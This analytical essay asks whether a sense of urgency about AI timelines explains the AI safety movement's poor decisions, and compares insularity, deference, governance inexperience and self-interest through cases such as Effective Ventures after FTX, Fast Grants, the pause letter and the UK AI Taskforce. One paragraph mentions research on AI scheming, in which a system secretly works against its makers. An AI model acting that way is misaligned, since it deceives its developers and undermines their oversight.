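*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) is a series of LessWrong posts by someone who helped propose responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company promises to stop development if tests reveal dangerous abilities. The series describes a plan the writer believed in two years earlier. The companies' promises would give researchers time to get safety research out of AI systems that were useful but not yet too powerful. Somebody would then have to turn the results into technical and political solutions. The writer thinks this last step got the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it".

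The plan explicitly assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve the technical problems without help from AI. Urgency was therefore a premise of the decision, though the writer doesn't describe anyone rushing.

Much of the plan had gone badly by 2026. Other companies wrote looser policies than Anthropic's, and then Anthropic loosened its own. *Have we already lost?* puts some of the failure down to its writer's naivety about governance, but expresses no regret about having expected AI too soon. It says progress has been fast enough that nobody can rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028, which is a problem for any plan that needed longer. If the movement's mistake had been to exaggerate the urgency, we would expect a disappointed planner to say there had been more time than they thought.

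The writer also worries about how much the movement has staked on Anthropic. In 2024 the company employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation, and by 2026 the writer thought it clearly employed most of it. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if profit and status distort its thinking, most of the field's best people will be working on the wrong thing. The writer says the community no longer really exists outside the company. One commenter called that an exaggeration because there are many other AI safety organisations. Another thought it was false for governance and policy but plausible for technical work.

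This concentration may not have been a mistake. The third part of *Have we already lost?* counts Anthropic's success as a reason for hope, because the company's best models now compete with OpenAI's even though it has less computing power. A reader of the first part doubted that the 2024 plan had belonged to the whole field, and called it the "Constellation Plan", after an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. If the reader is right, one circle mistook its own plan for the whole field's, which is the kind of error that critics of insularity have in mind.

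### Insularity

Insiders who blame insularity say decisions went wrong because nobody outside a small circle had a real chance to object. People in such a circle read the same things and get money from the same people, so they have trouble seeing a mistake they all make.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the close ties between people and organisations in the field. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR, which tests the most advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later took a safety post in the US government, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism, so the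 criticism is probably not exaggerated.

The best example of a mistake caused by insularity comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its answers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the main conferences and journals and therefore "reinvent" existing methods. A reviewer from outside their circle could have pointed them to those methods.

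If insularity is to blame, such mistakes should survive even when there is plenty of time to correct them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and management, told McLean that AI safety researchers get human values wrong because they don't consult social scientists. Researchers with a technical background often assume that everyone can agree on a set of values. Social scientists are more likely to think that norms come out of the way people deal with one another, and so can't be written down as a fixed list. If Hadfield is right, a shortage of time doesn't explain well why the field has kept making this mistake for years, when social scientists at the same universities could have pointed it out.

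### Deference

Deference is a different fault from insularity, because people can defer to someone they have never met, and members of a tight circle can argue constantly. It spreads the leaders' errors to everyone who trusts them. Among McLean's experts, Turner complained of "hero worship" towards figures such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano, and Ole Jorgensen thought many people defer without realising it.

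Deference makes organisations' mistakes happen together, even if it doesn't make them more frequent. Suppose ten organisations face the same question, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If they judge independently, two will be wrong on average, and the chance that eight or more are wrong is below one in 10,000. If all ten copy one leader who also has a 20% chance of being wrong, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten make the same mistake and none can show the others a better answer.

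Deference may also explain the rush into mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and traced it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. The week Transformer's article came out, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its own work in the area. But Hendrycks is one critic with his own view of what research matters, and the field may have been worth the investment. Money could also have produced the surge without deference. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics quoted by Transformer, joked that "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

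A deadline that everyone believes in can push many groups in the same direction, for instance towards projects that promise quick results, so errors that appear everywhere at once do not prove deference. A critic could tell the two explanations apart by comparing groups that have the same timelines but trust different people. If they make different choices, deference is the better explanation. It would also be evidence of deference if people dropped a research programme as soon as an admired leader lost interest, before any new results had come in.

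### Inexperience in governance

The claim about inexperience is that the people in charge didn't know what a well-run organisation does routinely. For example, they didn't keep a register of conflicts of interest or make sure that somebody was watching the accounts. We would expect people without such habits to make mistakes in quiet times as well as in a crisis.

Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, had received money from FTX. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into it in December 2022. According to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), one trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, and it wasn't always clear which organisation they were acting for. The charity gave its trustees and staff no formal training about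 conflicts of interest, and it didn't require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, when it was almost ten years old. It had financial policies but didn't stick to them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

When time really was short, the charity did much better. It reported the matter to its regulator, the Charity Commission, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The trustees without ties to FTX kept the two with ties out of the discussions and set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that the charity still held. They also asked the National Crime Agency for permission to deal with money that might have come from a crime. The charity later took independent legal advice and returned about $4.2 million. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly".

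So this board was careful in an emergency after being careless when nobody was hurrying it, which is close to the reverse of what the urgency explanation predicts. The comparison is limited because the trustees had legal advice and a regulator watching them after the collapse, and because the emergency had nothing to do with AI. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, so the weaknesses it identified were risks that weren't shown to have caused harm. Many other charities of the same size may have had similar gaps that went unnoticed, since regulators don't usually inspect charities whose donors stay solvent.

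People inside effective altruism have reached similar conclusions. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, written from within the organisation, includes a lesson headed *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*. A reader replied that reforming an organisation during a crisis is much harder and more expensive than building good systems beforehand. *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* goes further, arguing that governance failures have been common since the movement began. However, its writer claims no inside knowledge and was writing just after FTX's collapse, when any earlier lapse would have looked like part of a pattern.

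The heading about experience also suggests a link between the rival explanations. "Value alignment" here means sharing the movement's goals and outlook. An organisation that hires for it, and cares less about experience, will tend to appoint like-minded people who have never run anything. Critics could then fairly accuse it of both insularity and inexperience, which would result from the same hiring policy.

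Critics can also infer inexperience too easily from failure. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay blamed the state of the AI race partly on the "incompetence" of AI safety leaders, citing the "terribly executed" attempt to remove Altman. If the only sign of incompetence is that the attempt failed, calling the leaders incompetent doesn't explain the failure. Effective Ventures is a better example because the gaps in its rules existed before anything went wrong.

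### Self-interest and the appetite for power

A less flattering explanation is that people chose what gave them money, status or control, and used the danger from AI to justify it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) makes the milder charge that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who worry about AI when giving out jobs and grants. Ngo accepts that nobody can get much done without some of this, and that these strategies may be right.

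Ngo argues that the harm comes from how other people react. Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, so they look at who gains power, and they resist. Journalists write about AI safety as a conspiracy, critics attack its reliance on billionaires, and a rival movement campaigns for open-source AI. Ngo fears a loop in which the backlash makes the community more worried, so it seeks more control and provokes more backlash. The 2023 rumours of an effective altruist coup at OpenAI fit this account well. Whatever the directors' reasons, many people found it easy to believe they wanted the company for themselves.

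Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI when he published this. OpenAI is itself seeking enormous power and could benefit if AI safety groups had less influence. Ngo anticipated this objection, saying that people already discount for the ambitions of big companies. He was also one of McLean's 17 experts and made much the same criticism there, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent evidence. A later reader of the post argued that the backlash would have come anyway, because American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent.

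Founding the AI companies offered the founders wealth and control along with a chance to make AI safer, so it is the best example for anyone who suspects self-interest. But people who sincerely wanted to win a race for everyone's sake would have started companies too. The two motives should lead to different choices when the quickest way to reduce the danger would cost someone power. Someone driven by urgency should then be willing to give up control to save time, rather than accept delay to keep it as an ambitious person would. OpenAI's founders spent weeks arguing over control in 2017, when Sutskever thought AGI might be only a few years away. That looks more like a struggle for power, although some of them said they feared a dictatorship.

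Self-interest can also produce talk of urgency. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", in which they warn that AI could be catastrophic and then say they must build a safe version quickly, before somebody worse builds a dangerous one. A chief executive who says this may believe it, but the argument favours his company, so it is weaker evidence of real urgency than it would be from someone who stood to lose by hurrying.

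### Did urgency cause the other faults?

So far these explanations have been treated as alternatives to urgency, but urgency may also have partly caused them. Ngo gives three reasons why the AI safety community seeks power more than other movements do. The first is its stronger "sense of urgency and responsibility". Many members think the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. The community also cares a great deal about results, and it concentrates on elites with similar motives.

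Urgency may also cause insularity. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Such a person would skip writing academic papers, so outside reviewers who might have found mistakes would never see the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Hiring can become insular in the same way. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said that a stranger needs vetting and that it is "just so much easier" to hire someone he already knows.

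These remarks make the link plausible but don't show how strong it is. Hilton was describing what somebody might think, and Altair didn't mention timelines. Researchers across machine learning now post their papers online without waiting for reviewers, partly so that nobody else publishes the same result first, and they would do this whether or not they feared AI.

Better evidence comes from a list that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, published in 2023. He had asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and they tended to give three answers. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only being too busy is about time, and the first two answers are closer to insularity and inexperience.

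There are at least three ways in which urgency and insularity could be connected:

1. Belief in short timelines makes people stop consulting outsiders, and they then make mistakes that outsiders would have caught.
2. People in a closed circle convince one another that time is short, and then make mistakes because they hurry.
3. Something else makes people both insular and urgent, such as years of being ignored.

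The field's history suggests that its insularity did not originally come from short timelines. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor around 2000, and Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed this kind of work as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to the way people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers whom universities don't take seriously have to find colleagues and money elsewhere, even if they think AGI is decades away. And as powerful AI has come to look closer, the field has in one respect become less isolated. Saphra says AI safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

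Insularity may have been a cause of the urgency rather than a rival explanation for the decisions. Transformer cites a paper on research into scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its makers. The paper warns that most of the alarming claims come from a small, tight-knit set of researchers who have also argued that AGI could arrive soon, and that such a group tends to see what it expects. It compares them with scientists who read too much into apes' use of sign language about 50 years ago. But a small group can be right about when AGI will arrive, and its members may have reached their view separately. To show that the group caused the belief, a critic would need to compare people whose timelines shortened after they joined with outsiders who had seen the same evidence.

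It matters which of these is true, because an indirect cause is easy to miss. Suppose that insular groups make bad decisions 40% of the time and open groups 10% of the time, that haste has no direct effect, and that 60% of groups with short timelines are insular, compared with 40% of the rest. Groups with short timelines will then make bad decisions 28% of the time (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10), and the rest 22% of the time (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10).

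Urgency would add six points by making groups more insular. A critic who compared only insular groups might wrongly conclude that it was harmless, because the figure would be 40% whatever their timelines. But opening an insular group to outsiders would remove 30 points, so it would be a much better remedy than persuading its members that they had more time.

In governance, urgency may matter less as a cause of bad habits than as a reason for not fixing them. Julia Wise's *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023) describes a search for useful reforms after the FTX collapse. She interviewed about 20 people in six countries, but the project took only about two months of one person's work and found few reforms that were clearly worth making. The report also called for a full investigation of effective altruism's ties to FTX, which the movement still lacked.

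One of Wise's collaborators suggested in the comments that nobody had taken this on because many prominent people were concentrating on their own projects, "especially with the intensity around AI now". He also thought a similar disaster was unlikely soon, so prevention might not be very urgent. Another commenter replied that people can always put off something important that isn't urgent, until it is too late.

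But the collaborator also gave a reason unrelated to AI. No organisation was well placed to investigate, because Open Philanthropy had been something of a competitor to FTX's charities and the Centre for Effective Altruism had received a lot of FTX's money. If the rush to work on AI held reform back, effective altruist groups working on malaria or farm animals should have improved their governance sooner than those working on AI. If all the groups moved at the same pace, the shortage of independent investigators is the more likely explanation.

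## Fast actions later counted as successes

Members of the AI safety movement are now especially proud of some of its quickest projects, which suggests that a sense of urgency doesn't reliably spoil decisions. In 2023, people who feared that AI was moving too fast organised two open letters. With help from some of them, the British government set up a research team and hosted an international summit within months. But the people who praise these projects know how they turned out, so their praise needs to be checked as carefully as critics' blame.

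### A grant programme that took ten days to launch

Fast Grants, a Covid research fund, is a good comparison from outside AI because speed was its main purpose. Fortune (2023) traces it to a five-minute phone call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. During the first lockdowns, researchers were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to work on Covid. The fund opened about ten days after the two men had the idea, according to RealKM (2021), a website on knowledge management.

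Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that Fast Grants promised a decision within 48 hours on grants of $10,000 to $500,000. At the US National Institutes of Health, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful proposal in three rounds, according to an article on the blog Plawiuk (2021). Fast Grants skipped most of this review, but it accepted only scientists who ran their own research groups and were already working on Covid, so a university had in effect vetted them. The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week. Over 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, at roughly $190,000 each.

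The Future Fund's regranting programme worked at almost the same speed and scale as Fast Grants, with 72-hour reviews and an average grant of $185,000. Speed therefore explains very little of why Fast Grants is regarded as a triumph and the Future Fund is known mostly for its donor's crimes. But Fast Grants chose from a narrower group of applicants, and its founders later asked recipients what the money had achieved.

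Cowen reports in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 64% of the recipients who replied said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The grants helped fund SalivaDirect, a Covid spit test from Yale that couldn't get money in time from the university's own School of Public Health. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* quotes Cowen's conclusion that "we can do science funding better and faster in times of emergency".

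The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a funder was asking people it had given money to. The article on Plawiuk's blog mentions a poll of 81 recipients. If that was the same survey, and each of 260 grants had one recipient, then 52 people said their work depended on the grant and 179 didn't answer. Depending on how they would have answered, the share of all recipients who would say this could be anywhere from 20% (52 of 260) to 89% (231 of 260).

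Even a high figure would mainly show that the money mattered, not necessarily that the speed did. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the non-profit's year, reports similar answers from laboratories that used its free computer cluster. Of those that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped them up significantly. The cluster was not an emergency programme, so people may give such answers about any help they value.

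The survey also left out the applicants Fast Grants turned down, more than nine in ten of the total. If many of them soon found money elsewhere and did equally good work, the 48-hour decisions achieved less than the founders think. Still, the founders had very good reason to hurry, because Covid was killing thousands of Americans a day and a bad grant would usually have done little harm beyond wasting some money.

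### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, wrote its open letter under more obvious pressure from AI. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They assumed that AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected". Since the demand refers to GPT-4, they probably wrote at least that part in little more than a week.

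The organisers failed to check all the signatures before they appeared. Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and people added false names. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the list included Xi Jinping. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, was also briefly listed, though he hadn't signed. *FLI open letter*, a forum discussion of the launch, includes a suggestion to hold new names back for 6 to 48 hours for verification. The institute said on 31 March that it had improved its process. This is a rare case where a critic can identify the step skipped in haste and show that a day or two would have fixed the problem.

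More time would have helped less with the other complaints. Altman said an early version of the letter wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, an error that a phone call might have corrected. But Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four experts were concerned about the letter's use of their work. One of the cited papers was by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the recommendations but accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". Another month of drafting would not have settled their objection to its emphasis on imagined future minds.

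No pause followed. Six months later, in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate one. His key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting that conversation. He credited it with Senate hearings and pointed to a change in opinion polls.

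The institute had described its aims differently in the week of the launch. Its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and use the time to coordinate. It also hoped to build political will, so Tegmark didn't invent the second goal afterwards. But the goal that the letter had achieved came to sound like the main one, and he may have privately seen it that way all along. The letter is best judged by the aims the institute published in March, and by those it got a debate but failed to get a pause.

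Even the debate had other causes. ChatGPT had been available for four months, and politicians could try it. Aguirre (2024) writes in *The Pause Letter* that the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and "sparked a global debate", but he is the institute's executive director. Three of the 17 experts McLean interviewed thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Elmore, by contrast, recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. Barely three years later, she says, Americans rank AI danger above abortion or guns as an issue. But she campaigns for a pause, and AI also became much more powerful in those three years, which could have alarmed people without any letter.

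### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, has told Canadian parliamentarians that he initiated the statement in 2023, so it took at most five months. He had been thinking about the problem for much longer. In his April article *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) was already asking why more experts weren't speaking up.

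The organisers left out almost everything people might dispute. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that they didn't want a menu of 30 possible interventions because it "dilutes the message". They first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, before it spread to the big laboratories. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) notes that a 22-word sentence hardly has more nuance, but the new statement didn't call for a pause, and Altman signed it.

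Leaving so much out of the statement had drawbacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then published something close to a retraction, saying he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong discussion of the launch, one reader doubted that the signatories agreed on what could cause extinction. More weeks of drafting might have produced a clearer sentence, but fewer people would probably have signed it.

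This time the organisers verified signatures before adding them, and people complained about the wait. One commenter said that people he asked to sign couldn't find their names on the list, and called it the second such effort to lack "basic operational competence". Someone helping the organisers replied that a team was checking names as fast as it could. The organisers could have avoided both complaints by arranging more help with the checking before the launch, without changing the date.

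The center says the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders". Its best evidence is that the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. It also cites Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who said his government was "looking very carefully at this". Its third example, the White House press secretary, is weaker. She had laughed that spring when a reporter asked about AI killing everyone on Earth. Asked about the statement, she said that people must "first mitigate its risks", which could refer to almost any risk.

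Official interest predated the statement. Earlier in May the heads of the three laboratories had met President Biden, and Altman had testified to the Senate. The statement more plausibly made one particular fear respectable. A LessWrong commenter who signed it calls it "the most important statement on AI risk to date" and shows it to officials in talks. Others reject the premise. A week later the teaching company DeepLearning.AI responded with a newsletter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Some critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford.

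For people who dismiss the danger, the statement succeeded only in spreading a mistake. But whichever side is right, people who felt urgency carried out a plan competently. The center said that year that research and regulation both "need to happen quickly (due to unknown timelines on AI progress)". It was describing its general strategy, but it linked beliefs about timelines to speed more explicitly than anything in the public record of Altman's firing does.

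### A start-up inside the British government

In April 2023 the UK government committed £100 million to a team that soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a LessWrong post, the government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 and wanted similar "agility and delegated authority". This authority presumably let the team skip some approvals that civil servants usually need.

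AISI's *First Progress Report* says the team recruited an advisory board, hired professors from Oxford and Cambridge and announced four research partnerships in 11 weeks. The UK government boasted of hiring experts "at start-up speed". On 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce was 18 weeks old by its own count, its chair, Hogarth (2023), reported that he had tripled its research team's capacity and had 11 partner organisations. Two days later, the team showed its first results at the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks".

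The AI Safety Institute, formerly the Taskforce, called the summit "a major success". Other praise comes from people connected to the Taskforce. The Center for AI Safety lists advising the Taskforce on the summit's science sessions among its achievements for the year, and Krueger also worked with the Taskforce.

Whether they are right depends on what the summit was for. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute hoped that the British process would be the best chance of "slowing down" AI. By that standard the summit did badly, because its declaration obliged nobody to slow down. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had a more modest aim. He told a conference in Washington that one summit can't change the world but can help "create an institutional framework". The summit did help create one, and by early 2024 Britain's AI Safety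 Institute had begun testing advanced models before their release.

The summit also set up a panel of 96 experts to review the evidence on AI safety. Their first full report came out in late January 2025, nearly fifteen months later. *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says the panel's report ran to 300 pages. A hurried decision therefore led to a careful process, which suggests that hurrying does not always make people careless about what follows.

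### Waiting too long

Of the slow decisions, people in AI safety most openly regret keeping quiet. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his career human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. He thinks this set back public discussion "by years". Tegmark said much the same about people who feared looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and Hendrycks said many had voiced their concerns only in private.

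By Krueger's account, AI companies had become extremely powerful by the time researchers spoke up about the danger, which made the companies harder to regulate. The delay came from thousands of small decisions rather than a single one, and only people who believe in the danger will regret it. But it was a real downside of caution, and it bears directly on whether urgency was to blame.

In a less contested example from the first months of Covid, a saliva test that later did very well couldn't get money quickly enough from a university with an endowment of more than $30 billion. Effective Ventures took almost ten years to require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest, a rule it could have copied from another charity in an afternoon.

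### Fast and slow, good and bad

The following table sorts these cases, and some from earlier, by speed and result.

| | Counted as a good result | Counted as a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast Grants; the one-sentence statement; the Frontier AI Taskforce; Effective Ventures' response to FTX's collapse | The board's preparation for firing Altman; the pause letter's list of signatures |
| Slow | The expert report commissioned at Bletchley | Researchers' silence about extinction; Effective Ventures' rules on conflicts of interest |

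The pause letter as a whole doesn't belong among the successes, because it didn't bring about the pause it called for, though it may have succeeded at something else. The expert report also counts only provisionally. It came out in time for the next big summit, in Paris, but that is little evidence that it changed any policy.

The top left cell contains at least one fast action that succeeded, so haste isn't sufficient for failure, and the slow failure in the bottom right cell shows that it isn't necessary either. A critic who blames a failed decision on haste therefore has to say what else was wrong, or why haste was worse in that case than in the others.

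The table can't be used to estimate how often fast decisions fail. Two of its six fast entries went badly, but all six are famous cases that somebody picked by hand. Fast Grants is there because it worked. An emergency fund that gave its money to the wrong laboratories in April 2020 and then closed would probably have left no survey and few articles. Post-mortems have the opposite bias because they collect failures, and combining a list of successes with a list of failures doesn't produce a fair sample.

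An entry's place in the table also depends on who grades it. The editors at DeepLearning.AI would put the statement on the right. Aguirre might put the summit there too if he graded it by whether AI slowed down.

### What the successes had in common

A fast action can go well even if it is hard to reverse. People who defend a quick decision often say that it was easy to undo, and that is true of Fast Grants, which could have stopped after any batch, and of the Taskforce, which a minister could have closed after a bad year. But the statement was hard to undo, because nobody who signed it could later deny having called AI an extinction risk, although Schneier came close.

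Altman's firing complicates the idea further. OpenAI reinstated him within five days, but three of the four directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats and the oversight they had wanted to strengthen. A step is safely reversible only if reversing it would leave the people who took it about as well off as they were before.

Small stakes helped Fast Grants more clearly. The average grant was less than 0.4% of the money, so the founders could make many mistakes and still do well overall. The £100 million for the Taskforce was a large bet, yet the British government seems content with it. The Future Fund's regrants were as small as Fast Grants' awards, but they all depended on one donor, and many grantees lost their money at the same moment. Spreading money over hundreds of decisions protects a funder from separate mistakes, such as misjudging a researcher, but not from a fault that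 all the decisions share.

Experience is harder to assess, because organisations like to advertise it. Hogarth's team claimed 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research, which helps with testing models but much less with getting 28 governments to sign a declaration. The Future of Life Institute had been organising open letters since 2015, but it still let false names onto its list of signatories in 2023 and apparently had no procedure ready for a letter that spread before its release. Inexperience is probably a better explanation at OpenAI. Sutskever himself blamed it, and a director who had been through a contested dismissal might have thought to phone Microsoft.

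Preparation is the explanation that holds up best, even for Fast Grants, whose founders planned for only ten days and underestimated demand by a factor of ten or more. They succeeded because other people had prepared. Universities had already chosen and equipped the scientists, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, could host the programme. The Taskforce similarly borrowed its design from the Vaccine Taskforce. Krueger had worried about extinction for years before he proposed the statement.

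When things went wrong, it was usually at a step people hadn't prepared for. The institute had consulted experts about the text of its letter but wasn't ready to verify the signatures. The Future Fund spent about three months testing how regranting might do harm, but that work would not have shown how a failure at FTX would affect the fund's grantees.

The cases are too few to prove much, and anyone who knows a plan failed can find something its makers hadn't prepared for. But preparation has a practical advantage over the other conditions, because people can do it before they know when they will have to act. Sutskever had at least a year to plan for the aftermath of Altman's removal, even if the vote had to be quick and secret.
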